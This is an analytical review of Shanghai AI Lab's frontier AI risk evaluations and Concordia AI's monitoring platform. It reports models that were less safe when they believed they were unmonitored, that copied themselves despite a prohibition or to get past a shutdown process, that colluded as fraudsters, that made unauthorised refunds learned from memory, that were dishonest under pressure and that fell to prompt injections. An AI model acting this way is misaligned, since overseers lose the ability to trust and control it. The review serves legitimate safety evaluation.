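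The shift is the number of points by which the person moved in the model's direction. Someone who rated nuclear energy at 4 and ended at 6 has a shift of +2. Someone who started at 8, heard the case against it and ended at 9 has a shift of −1. The laboratory counted a conversation as a success if the shift was above zero. (It also gives a second definition, in which the final opinion has to agree with the model's side. A move from 8 to 7 would pass the first definition but arguably not the second.)

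The yellow line was a safety score of 0.4, which means a success rate above 60 percent. These are the results for the nine models in the laboratory's table:

| Model | Successful conversations (%) | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3 | 2.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4 | 2.36 |
| o4-mini | 54.3 | 2.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2 | 1.89 |
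| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.1 | 1.83 |

Only Claude 4 Sonnet crossed the line, and this probably wasn't due to chance. If the participants' conversations were spread evenly over the ten models the laboratory says it used, each model had about 2,700, and chance would move a success rate by only about two points either way.

The average shifts are harder to interpret. With Qwen2.5-72B, about 41 percent of people moved towards the model's side, 28 percent moved away from it, and the rest didn't move. If the model's average shift of 1.83 points covered everyone, the people it persuaded would have had to move more than five points each, which doesn't fit the small spread that the laboratory reports. The averages therefore probably cover only some of the conversations, such as the successful ones. If so, a typical persuaded person moved about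 two points on a ten-point scale, and the average effect on everyone was well below that.

It is also uncertain how much of the movement the models caused. The laboratory compared them with one another, but not with a human persuader, a leaflet or no conversation at all, so we can infer little about uplift from a success rate of 50 percent. The design could even produce successes without any persuasion. A person who starts at 1 can only move up, which is always the direction the model argues for. If people's ratings were slightly careless, those who started at the ends of the scale would tend to drift towards the middle when they rated again an hour later, and the laboratory would count the drift as persuasion. This matters less for the ranking of the models, since it would affect all of them in much the same way.

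With human participants, eight of the nine models were green. The finding that "most" models were in the yellow zone came from two further experiments, in which models tried to persuade another model. In one, o4-mini played the voter on the same nine topics, and eight of ten persuaders passed 60 percent, with Claude 4 Sonnet at 93.7 percent. In a published example, the voter's rating of a ban on single-use plastics rose from 1 to 8 after a series of statistics, compliments and concessions. In the other experiment, o4-mini decided how to vote on ballot measures, and the persuaders' success rates ranged from 56.8 percent for the smallest Llama model to 97.2 percent for Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

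Shanghai AI Lab found that models are easier to persuade than people. Across the models tested, the success rate averaged 76 percent against the artificial voter and 51 percent against people, and the lab warns against using models as direct stand-ins for people in risk assessments. But its summary puts most models in the yellow zone "due to their effective influence on humans", and the human results support that rating for only one model. For the others, the evidence shows only that they could persuade o4-mini, which is a different risk, worth tracking if AI agents come to negotiate with each other.

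All the conversations took place in a single session, so nobody knows whether the opinions lasted.

### Strategic deception and scheming

The laboratory measured honesty with an existing test called MASK. A tester first asks the model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then gives it a reason to lie, such as an instruction to defend a false claim. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model's statement under pressure matches its earlier answer. Comparing the model's own answers avoids part of the problem of inferring its beliefs.

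Scores ranged from 45.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3 to 93.5 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. The yellow line was 40 percent, so every model was in the green zone. That line is generous, because a model could contradict its own stated belief in well over half of cases and still qualify for routine deployment. Ability also did not guarantee honesty. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about the facts 84 percent of the time but honest under pressure only 49 percent of the time.

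The other test was for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in an evaluation to hide an ability. The laboratory measured each model's normal accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions, then told the model to aim for a particular lower or higher score. It treated hitting the target as a bad sign. For targets below their normal accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 came within 11 points on average, while QwQ-32B missed by 56 because it mostly kept answering correctly.

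This test measures obedience more than scheming. The laboratory defines sandbagging as underperforming to avoid oversight, but the models in the test underperformed because the tester told them to. In the terms used for loss of control, the test covers capability but not propensity. It shows that some models can control their scores quite precisely, which a scheming model would need to do, but not whether any model would do so on its own initiative.

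The formula that converts results to a safety score also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it never gives a score below about 0.85, so no model could fall under the yellow line of 0.4. It also gives the best scores to the models that hit their targets most closely. The laboratory reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 came near the line, so it presumably used a different version of the formula for its chart.

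Its summary puts most models in the green zone for this area and "certain reasoning models" in the yellow zone. The detailed discussion names no model that fell below either line, and DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models near a line, is not a reasoning model.

### Uncontrolled AI research and development

The laboratory tested whether models behave worse when they think nobody is watching, on the theory that a model which did so could mislead the researchers who develop it. It did not test models doing AI research, although the name suggests it did, because it could not separate a model's behaviour from the rest of a complex research system.

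The laboratory told each model that improving its capabilities was central to its purpose, and that safety training might get in the way. It also told the model either that it was being evaluated and its answers were monitored, or that it was in real use and unmonitored. The laboratory then tried a range of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and compared their success rates between the two conditions. The yellow line was a safety score of 0.8, meaning that jailbreaks worked 20 percentage points more often without monitoring.

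Most models' behavior hardly changed under supposed monitoring, and several behaved slightly better without it. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. Jailbreaks worked on it 13 percent of the time under supposed monitoring and 35 percent of the time without it, a gap of 22 points. The gap was the same in a multi-turn version of the test.

In a second experiment, the models judged whether their own earlier answers were safe. A deceptive model might call more of its answers safe while under evaluation, to look good. The largest such increase was half a point, and most models judged their answers more harshly when monitored.

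DeepSeek-R1 thus fell below one of the two lines, but the summary reports that no model crossed the yellow line for this area. Shanghai AI Lab gave more weight to the second experiment, which it considers closer to real AI development. That is defensible by itself, but for persuasion the laboratory let the more alarming experiments decide the zone, even though the human trial was more realistic. It gives no general rule for combining tests that disagree. Applying one would probably have changed the result in at least one of these two areas.

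### Self-replication

Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to, whereas earlier studies of self-replication mostly tested whether they could do so when instructed. It set up each model as an agent running a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that can start and stop copies of a program. The agent had to keep the service's response times acceptable. When requests built up, it had to find its own solution, and one option was to start more copies of itself. Each model had ten trials.

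The safety score combines how often the model copied itself, how often it made more copies than the task required, and the total number of copies. The yellow line was 0.4. Qwen2.5-72B made more copies than required in all ten trials, for a total of 66. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B without reasoning also made too many copies in every trial. The two Claude models copied themselves in every trial but never made more copies than required, and three smaller or older models never copied themselves.

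Under the formula, a model that always copies itself but never makes more copies than needed cannot score below 0.5, so a model enters the yellow zone because of its excess copies. This is reasonable, because a human engineer would normally start more copies of an overloaded service, and the agents had permission to do so. But it means that the first column of results, with its many rates of 100 percent, mostly measures competence at a routine task.

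The word "self-replication" is also an exaggeration for closed models. The laboratory reached them over the internet, so their weights stayed on the developers' servers and only the program that sends them requests multiplied on the cluster. The laboratory acknowledges this difference. If such a copy escaped, it would stop working as soon as the developer cut off access. The open-weight models ran on the cluster itself, so they came closer to the real danger.

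In a more telling experiment, the laboratory told four models not to use or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. In a further version, it also told them that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced.

| Model | Trials with copies, normal task (%) | With the prohibition (%) | With the prohibition and a shutdown threat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 |
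| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The laboratory sees o4-mini's rise from 20 to 30 percent as a sign that a threat to the model's survival made it more willing to break the rules. That rise is one trial out of ten, though excess copying also rose, from none of the trials to two. The result for Claude 4 Sonnet seems more important. It copied itself in every trial despite the prohibition, yet the laboratory calls its behaviour conservative because it never made too many copies. A safety score that counts copies without considering whether the model had permission to make them does not capture what "uncontrolled" is supposed to mean.

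It is also unclear which zone the models fall in. The detailed discussion places AI agents in general in the yellow zone, while the summary places most models in the green zone and some reasoning models in the yellow. But Qwen2.5-72B, which had the worst result, is not a reasoning model. In the models the laboratory could test with reasoning both on and off, reasoning reduced overshooting from 70 to 50 percent of trials for Qwen3-8B and from 100 to 80 percent for Qwen3-32B.

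### Collusion

To test collusion, the laboratory simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters. Qwen2.5-32B always played the ordinary users, and the 18 models took turns playing the fraudsters. The fraudsters could post publicly, message victims privately and plan with one another. The main measure was the share of ordinary users who lost money.

DeepSeek-R1 was the most effective, defrauding 41 percent of the users, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 17 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 with 11 percent each. The Llama and Qwen models reached 6 percent at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to take part when the harmful purpose was obvious. DeepSeek-R1's agents made a fake website, although they had been told to produce only text.

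To measure the effect of cooperation, the laboratory ran DeepSeek-R1 again with the fraudsters unable to communicate, and the share of victims fell from 41 to 17 percent. This is the best evidence in the 2025 report that testing models one at a time can miss a risk. The experiment shows that the fraudsters could cooperate in a crime, but they had been told to commit fraud, so it doesn't show that they would start one on their own. The 41 percent figure also can't be used to estimate how many human users would fall for the same schemes, because the laboratory had already found models easier to persuade than people.

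Shanghai AI Lab set no yellow line and assigned no zone here, because a systemic risk depends on people and institutions as much as on the model. The argument is sound, but it also applies to other areas. The laboratory drew a line for cyber offence, even though a hacking score also depends on how well people defend their networks.

### Lower safety scores in newer models

The laboratory found the decline in safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion particularly alarming. Comparing older and newer models from the same developer is the clearest way to check this decline. The Claude and Qwen figures below are for models without reasoning, and a dash means the laboratory reported no human trial for one or both models.

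| Older and newer model | Hacking tasks solved (%) | People persuaded (%) | Simulated users defrauded (%) | Honest under pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 17.5, 22.5 | 43.5, 54.3 | 4, 6 | 50.9, 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.0, 22.5 | 58.3, 63.1 | 10, 11 | 74.2, 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0, 25.0 | – | 11, 41 | 45.2, 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B | 2.5, 5.0 | – | 4, 6 | 52.4, 45.3 |

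Every comparison in the first three columns of figures goes in the direction the laboratory describes, but most of the changes are small. A rise from 20.0 to 22.5 percent is one more task out of 40, and a rise from 4 to 6 percent is two more simulated victims. The large changes are between DeepSeek's older and newer models, which differ in more than date because only the newer one is a reasoning model.

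In all three areas where scores fell, the safety score is one minus a success rate, so it has to fall when a model gets better at the task, whatever happens to its safeguards. The decline is therefore good evidence that dangerous abilities were growing, but weaker evidence that developers were neglecting safety. Honesty, which depends less on raw ability, improved in three of the four pairs. On PACEBench, Claude 4 Sonnet scored lower than its predecessor, 31.7 against 41.7.

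A single round of tests can't show which way the trend was going. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post announcing Concordia AI's later monitoring platform, criticizes one-off outside evaluations in general for the same reason. Shanghai AI Lab retested five of the seven areas in February 2026, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical risks, where its first results had been the least conclusive.

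## The revision of February 2026: version 1.5

Shanghai AI Laboratory published version 1.5 of its technical report (the 2026 report) on 15 February 2026, seven months after its first results. The framework document stayed at version 1.0, with the same domains, areas, and red and yellow lines. The project's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.5 as an "incremental update" with newer models and tests. The framework itself changed in July 2026, when the laboratory and Concordia AI released version 2.0. Tse and colleagues still treated that version as current in November.

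In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab sorted models into green and yellow zones. In its 2026 report, the lab gives scores but no zones. It concludes that current risks are "manageable" without specifying a threshold.

All 21 authors work at the laboratory, and they thank Concordia AI only for its part in the earlier framework and report. They retested five of the seven areas and give no reason for leaving out the other two, collusion and biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI's staff had run the biological and chemical tests in 2025, so its absence might explain why those were left out, but not why collusion was. Concordia AI has continued testing on its own monitoring platform, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

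Shanghai AI Lab gives four reasons for the update. Models had become better at reasoning and coding, more of them were working as agents, and researchers had identified new kinds of risk. Open-weight models had also come to account for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. To support the first reason, the laboratory cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. The two rounds of testing closed on 10 July 2025 and 31 January 2026, so by that estimate the length would have roughly doubled between them.

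The 2026 report lists 13 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Eight are Chinese and seven have open weights. None of them was among the 18 models listed in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. The laboratory also used models outside this list for some experiments, and no model was used in every experiment.

| Area | New experiment | Models | Countermeasure tested |
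|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Larger and harder set of attacks | 10 of the 13 | Paired attack and repair agents |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Model-on-model tests of 2025, repeated | 10 of the 13 | Training a model to resist persuasion |
| Strategic deception | Training on flawed data | 4 of the 13 | Cleaner training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents that build up memory and tools | 11 of the 13 | Safety reminders |
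| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents on the Moltbook network | 4, two of them outside the 13 | None |
| Self-replication | Keeping a service running as it is cut back | The 18 models of 2025 | None |
| Biological and chemical risks | None | – | – |
| Collusion | None | – | – |

The laboratory summarised several of its 2025 experiments but reported no new results for them. These included the hacking competition tasks, the persuasion trial with human participants, and the tests for sandbagging and honesty under pressure. The report therefore has no human persuasion results or standard honesty scores for GPT-5.2 or any other closed model on its list.

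Version 1.5 also treats open-weight models more narrowly than the stated reasons for the update would suggest. The laboratory measured the models' hacking and persuasion abilities as released, without the harmful further training that Tse and colleagues want such tests to include.

### Harder cyberattacks

PACEbench, the laboratory's test of attacks without human help, grew from 15 exercises to 32. It now has 17 single flaws in real software, seven networks of several machines, five chained attacks in which one break-in has to lead to the next, and three systems behind firewalls. The networks and the chained attacks each count for 30 percent of the total, and the other two groups for 20 percent each. Every model had up to five attempts at each exercise. These are Shanghai AI Lab's results, with all scores out of 100:

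| Model | Single flaws | Networks | Chained attacks | Firewalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 | 37 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 37 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 35 | 26 | 13.3 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35 | 26 | 6.7 | 0 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41 | 21 | 6.7 | 0 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47 | 16 | 6.7 | 0 | 16.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 33.3 | 15.3 |
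| Seed-OSS-36B | 29 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited 10 of the 17 single flaws. Models did worse on networks, where they had to find the vulnerable machines first and often wasted effort on secure ones. No model completed the most complex chained attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine but could not use it to reach the next, partly because they lost track of the overall goal.

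The table is inconsistent with the laboratory's discussion of the firewalls. In the table, three models receive a third of the points, which would be one firewall each, but according to the text, no model got past any. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total would fall to about 27, GPT-5.2's to 21 and MiniMax-M2.1's to under 9. The top two would keep their places.

The chained-attack scores don't fit the stated rules either. The laboratory says that each of the five exercises counts as a success or a failure, which allows only scores of 0, 20, 40 and so on. The scores of 6.7 and 13.3 suggest that the laboratory gave partial credit for reaching an intermediate stage.

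Shanghai AI Lab concluded that the threat of advanced autonomous attacks remained low "at the current capability stage". That was a reasonable assessment of the models available in January 2026, but it is weak evidence about later ones. The laboratory expected ability to matter most in long attacks against defended targets, where a model that keeps track of its goal for longer would gain the most points.

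The countermeasure sets two agents against each other. A red agent breaks into a web application and reports the flaw, a blue agent rewrites the code, and the cycle repeats. A repair counts as a success only if the attack fails and the application still works. The blue agent's success rate reached 90 percent after five rounds. None of its repairs broke the application, whereas up to 60 percent of repairs took the service down in a comparison system whose agents cooperated. The adversarial version also used about 18 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process).

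This is a promising way to repair software, but it doesn't make the tested models less able to attack. The benefit depends on whether the owners of vulnerable systems use it before attackers find the same flaws.

### Models persuading other models

Shanghai AI Lab repeated its two experiments in which one model tries to persuade another, first on controversial topics and then on how to vote.

| Persuader | Opinion moved its way (%) | Average shift (points) | Vote influenced (%) |
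|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 | 4.87 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 5.21 | 92.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.1 | 3.97 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.5 | 3.25 | 87.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 95.3 | 3.37 | 68.0 |
| Grok-4 | 92.2 | 3.62 | 79.2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 90.7 | 4.37 | 91.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 89.0 | 3.96 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6 | 2.69 | 65.3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 82.2 | 3.64 | 94.4 |

The average success rate in the first experiment was 92 percent, up from 76 percent in 2025. The laboratory takes this as evidence that newer reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier ones. The voting results are less clear, since the best score in 2026, 94.4 percent, was slightly below the 97.2 percent that QwQ-32B reached in 2025.

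The two experiments also rank the models differently. Doubao Seed 1.8 came last at changing opinions and first at influencing votes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first at changing opinions and came seventh on votes. So persuasion may not be a single ability that a threshold can refer to. GPT-5.2 was near the bottom in both, but the scores don't distinguish between being less able to persuade and being less willing to try.

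In both experiments, all ten models exceeded the 60 percent success rate that marked the yellow line in 2025. The 2025 tests had shown that models are easier to persuade than people, so these results can't establish how dangerous the new models are to a human audience.

To counter persuasion, the laboratory trained the models being persuaded. It took 9,566 records of how people had behaved in persuasion conversations and used GPT-4o to add plausible reasoning and personality traits. It trained two Qwen2.5 models to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for keeping strongly held positions.

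Eight persuaders then tried to persuade the two models. After training, the larger model's average shift fell by 49 percent, from 3.29 points to 1.68. The laboratory reports that the smaller model's average shift fell by 62 percent, from 3.56 to 1.34, but the eight results for the untrained small model average about 3.33, which would make the reduction about 60 percent. The trained models kept their scores on general tests such as coding and science questions.

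Those tests don't measure whether a model still changes its position when it should. A model that rejects every argument would have an average shift of zero, the best possible result on these tests, but no one could correct it by giving it a good argument. A better test would include persuaders with good evidence and count how often the model wrongly kept its position. The training also leaves the persuaders as capable as before, so it would protect AI agents from manipulation but not people.

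### Broad dishonesty from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads well beyond the subject of the training that caused it. For example, a model trained on incorrect medical advice might start lying about unrelated matters. Shanghai AI Lab tried to produce this effect in four open-weight models: Seed-OSS-36B, Hunyuan-A13B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B.

The laboratory trained copies of each model on sets of answers about mathematics, programming or medicine. Some sets were correct, some had subtle errors and some had severe ones. It then measured honesty under pressure with MASK, which it had also used in 2025. It added DeceptionBench, which tests for cases where a model's reasoning agrees with its apparent belief but its final answer contradicts that belief.

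Training on errors made all four models more dishonest and deceptive. Subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones, and sometimes more. This matters because a developer's checks are most likely to miss subtle errors.

In a second experiment, which used no deliberately wrong answers, a model talked with simulated users, some of them biased, and then trained on the conversations they had rated highly. Training to please biased users made the model more dishonest. The effect was larger when the model imitated the preferred conversations than when it learned from comparisons between good and bad ones. The laboratory acknowledges that real users are less consistent than simulated ones, so the effect may differ in size in a commercial product.

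The countermeasure was to clean the training data. The laboratory kept a fixed amount of good general instructions and mixed in wrong medical answers at rates from 50 percent down to 1 percent. Dishonesty fell as the share of wrong answers fell. But even at 1 percent, the dishonesty rate was about 30 percentage points higher than the original model's for Qwen3-235B and 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B.

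The wrong answers, one in every hundred examples, may not have caused all of that increase. Measuring their effect requires a comparison with a model that had the same extra training but no wrong answers. The laboratory included such a control group, but in its discussion it measures the increase from the original model, before any extra training. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. If the clean data alone had raised dishonesty by 20 points, for example, the wrong answers would account for only 10 of Qwen3-235B's 30 points.

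The laboratory also assesses cleaning inconsistently. It calls the method "effective" in its list of changes, but in its detailed discussion it describes the improvement as marginal and the method as insufficient. The second description fits the results better. The experiment shows how a developer could make a model dishonest by accident, but it does not establish how dishonest the models on the market were.

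### Agents that learn the wrong lessons

The 2025 tests for uncontrolled AI research checked whether models behaved worse when they appeared to be unobserved. The 2026 experiments examine a more ordinary problem, where an agent becomes less safe as it learns from its own experience. Shanghai AI Lab calls this "misevolution".

This could happen through memory. Suppose a customer-service agent has a record of past conversations, and those where it offered a refund received the best ratings. When a new customer complains, the agent finds those conversations and offers a refund again, although nobody has authorised it. It has learned to seek good ratings at its employer's expense.

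The laboratory tested 11 models on 40 such cases, apparently ten in each of four fields. Each case gave the agent a list of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. The laboratory used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether each response was safe. It also tried adding a safety reminder to the agent's instructions. The figures below are averages for the 11 models.

| Field | Unsafe without memory (%) | Unsafe with memory (%) | Unsafe with memory and a reminder (%) |
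|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field under any condition. Every other model became much less safe with memory. The reminder reduced the overall rate of unsafe responses from 66 to 53 percent, but its effect was inconsistent. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 100 percent to zero in sales but stayed at 100 percent in customer service, and two models were less safe in sales with the reminder than without it.

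Each field has ten cases, so a single response moves a model's score by ten points, and small differences between models mean little. The increase in customer service, from almost no unsafe responses to nearly nine in ten, is far too large to be chance. Because the laboratory designed the cases, including the misleading experience, they show how strongly a bad record can influence an agent, but a developer would still need to find out how often real work produces such a record.

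The other experiments tested agents' use of tools, which are programs that an agent writes or downloads to help with its work. In 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for one task and later faced a similar but more sensitive task. The agents reused the tool unsafely in 24 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model. In another 371 cases, the agent looked for code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and found a project containing malicious code. The models used the project in 82 to 95 percent of cases.

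A safety reminder greatly reduced some models' rates in the GitHub test. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 95 to 3 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86 to 3, and GPT-5.2's from 84 to 21. Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B hardly changed, at 87 and 89 percent. For tool reuse, the average across the ten models given the reminder fell only from 43 to 35 percent.

The laboratory concludes that reminders give only superficial protection. This is fair for memory and tool reuse, but too sweeping for malicious downloads. The three models that improved most could evidently recognise dangerous code but usually didn't check for it until reminded. A developer could fix much of this with little effort. Models that didn't respond to reminders would need an external safeguard, such as running downloaded code in isolation.

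### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Most run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model control files, a web browser and messaging apps on its user's computer. An OpenClaw agent keeps its basic instructions in a "SOUL" file, which it can rewrite. Shanghai AI Lab wanted to know whether agents would rewrite these files after spending time on the network, and whether that would make them easier to attack.

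It ran agents for 48 hours, based on four models: MiniMax-M2.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B. The agents' starting files ranged from trusting to security-minded. Agents based on stronger models, especially MiniMax-M2.1, changed their files more, while agents with security-minded files mostly left them unchanged.

The laboratory then tested the models against 30 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. Twelve were on pages imitating the agents' own platform, and 18 were on fake versions of other sites, such as banks and online shops. The laboratory tested each model first with its original file and then with the file that one MiniMax-M2.1 agent had rewritten.

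| Model | Successful attacks before, out of 30 | Successful attacks after, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

The laboratory concludes that the agents preserved their safety when they modified themselves on Moltbook. The evidence is weak, because three of the four models used a file written by another model. DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from MiniMax-M2.1's instructions, but its improvement does not show what its own changes would have done. Only MiniMax-M2.1 used a file written by an agent running the same model, and its result changed by one attack.

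The network's content probably also influenced the outcome. Of its 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety, which the laboratory attributes to human interference. Agents that read many warnings about attacks might well write more careful instructions. The same ability to rewrite instructions could make agents less safe on a network where the popular posts encouraged trust or recklessness.

The experiment did reveal a monitoring problem. OpenClaw agents stored what they had learned in six forms, including notes, logs, program code and the SOUL file, so an overseer who checked only the SOUL file could miss a harmful change elsewhere. The laboratory's own attack test covered only that file.

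### Self-replication under threat of shutdown

Shanghai AI Lab retested the 18 models from 2025 for self-replication, in the same 21 configurations. Each model again ran a service on a cluster of machines, but this time an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources. The agent's instructions were to keep the service available. Adding copies in the same place worked only briefly, because the process removed those too. The lasting solution was to set up the service separately, where the process could not reach it.

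Most models detected the threat and made at least one new copy, but few found the lasting solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning found it in 70 percent of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40 percent. Fourteen of the 21 configurations never found it. Several kept adding copies that the process then removed, and others set up a new service but went on making more. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most excess copies, 90, and found the lasting solution in 20 percent of trials.

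The agents had orders to keep the service running, so a model that moved it was also completing its assigned task. The laboratory describes the successful cases as escapes and links them to survival pressure, but the test measures whether a model can get around a resource limit when its instructions give it a reason to. To test for a self-preservation motive, the laboratory would need a version without those orders, or one in which letting the service stop was clearly acceptable.

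The excess copies are more worrying because the task didn't require them. Many came from agents that failed to check whether their last action had worked, which suggests poor judgement more than a plan, but such agents could still use up a company's computing capacity.

### Whether the two rounds can be compared

For cyber offence, deception and uncontrolled AI research, both the models and the tests changed between the two rounds, so readers can't tell how much of a difference in scores comes from each. To measure the effect of one, a laboratory has to keep the other constant, by giving new models the old test or old models the new test.

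For cyber offence, comparing the 2025 and 2026 scores directly could be misleading because the test changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7 on PACEbench in 2025, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.5 in 2026. This drop doesn't show that Anthropic's models became worse at hacking, since the later test had more than twice as many exercises, and chained attacks, which no model completed in 2025, counted for 30 points instead of 20.

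The self-replication tests show how much a new scenario alone can change the results, because the models were the same in both years. The table gives the share of trials in which a model made too many copies.

| Model | Overloaded service, 2025 (%) | Threat of shutdown, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 100 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 0 | 70 |
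| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 90 |

Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B went from making too many copies in every trial to never doing so, while the Claude models moved sharply the other way. Qwen3-32B made too many copies in most trials in both years. Shanghai AI Lab had called the Claude models' behaviour conservative in 2025, but that evidently applied to only one situation. For every model in the table except Qwen3-32B, a zone based on one test would have been wrong about the model's behaviour in the other. This is a good reason to use several scenarios per area and base the zone on the worst result, at least until testers know which scenario is closest to real use.

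Persuasion between models is the only area where the laboratory gave new models essentially the same tests, so the rise from 76 to 92 percent is the best evidence of a trend across the two reports. But a change in the selection of models could account for part of the rise. The 2025 group included small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, while the smallest model of known size in the 2026 group had 36 billion parameters.

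In 2025, safety scores had fallen in newer models in three areas, which were persuasion, collusion and cyber. The trend can be followed in the 2026 report only for persuasion, because the report has no collusion results and its cyber results are on a different scale.

Changing the tests is still right when the old ones have become too easy or miss an important danger. The usual way to keep results comparable over time is to run a few old models on the new test, or to keep some of the old exercises and report their scores separately. The laboratory could probably report the old PACEbench exercises separately with almost no extra work. It says it added 17 exercises to the original 15, so the new models have presumably already attempted the old set, and their scores on those 15 would show whether hacking ability had risen since July 2025.

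The yellow lines need the same attention. In 2025 the line for PACEbench was 50 points. If the laboratory had kept it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would appear less dangerous than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, purely because the test was harder. Each time the test changes, a developer that uses the framework would have to set a new line based on the threat, by working out which of the new exercises an attacker would need a model to solve.

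## Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models

Shanghai AI Lab's two rounds of testing were seven months apart and shared few tests, so they showed little about trends. Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track trends directly. The platform runs the same tests on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and Concordia AI publishes the results in periodic reports. The platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

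The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It does not cover persuasion, although the Shanghai framework sets lines for that risk.

Regular reports are much quicker to produce than a new version of a framework, but they can lag behind new models. Concordia AI published its report on the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May, two months after the quarter ended. Some trackers instead publish a separate report on each new model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, had 78 such reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by late November 2026. The newest, on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were dated that month.

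### From test results to a Risk Index

Concordia AI gives each model two scores in each domain. The Capability Score measures dangerous ability, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Safety Score measures how reliable the model's safeguards and honesty are. The Risk Index combines the two, so a model ranks as most dangerous if it has a high Capability Score and a low Safety Score.

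These are the main tests that Concordia AI discussed in its first report:

- **Cyber offence:** WMDP-Cyber tests knowledge of cyberattacks, CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit tests the ability to exploit flaws, and CyBench is the set of 40 hacking tasks that Shanghai AI Lab also used.
- **Biological risks:** BioLP-Bench asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures, and two parts of LAB-Bench cover cloning experiments and DNA and protein sequences. SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio measure how often models refuse harmful requests.
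- **Chemical risks:** WMDP-Chem tests knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, and SOSBench-Chem measures refusals.
- **Loss of control:** MASK measures whether a model stays honest under pressure.

A further test, StrongReject, measures how well models withstand 31 kinds of jailbreak.

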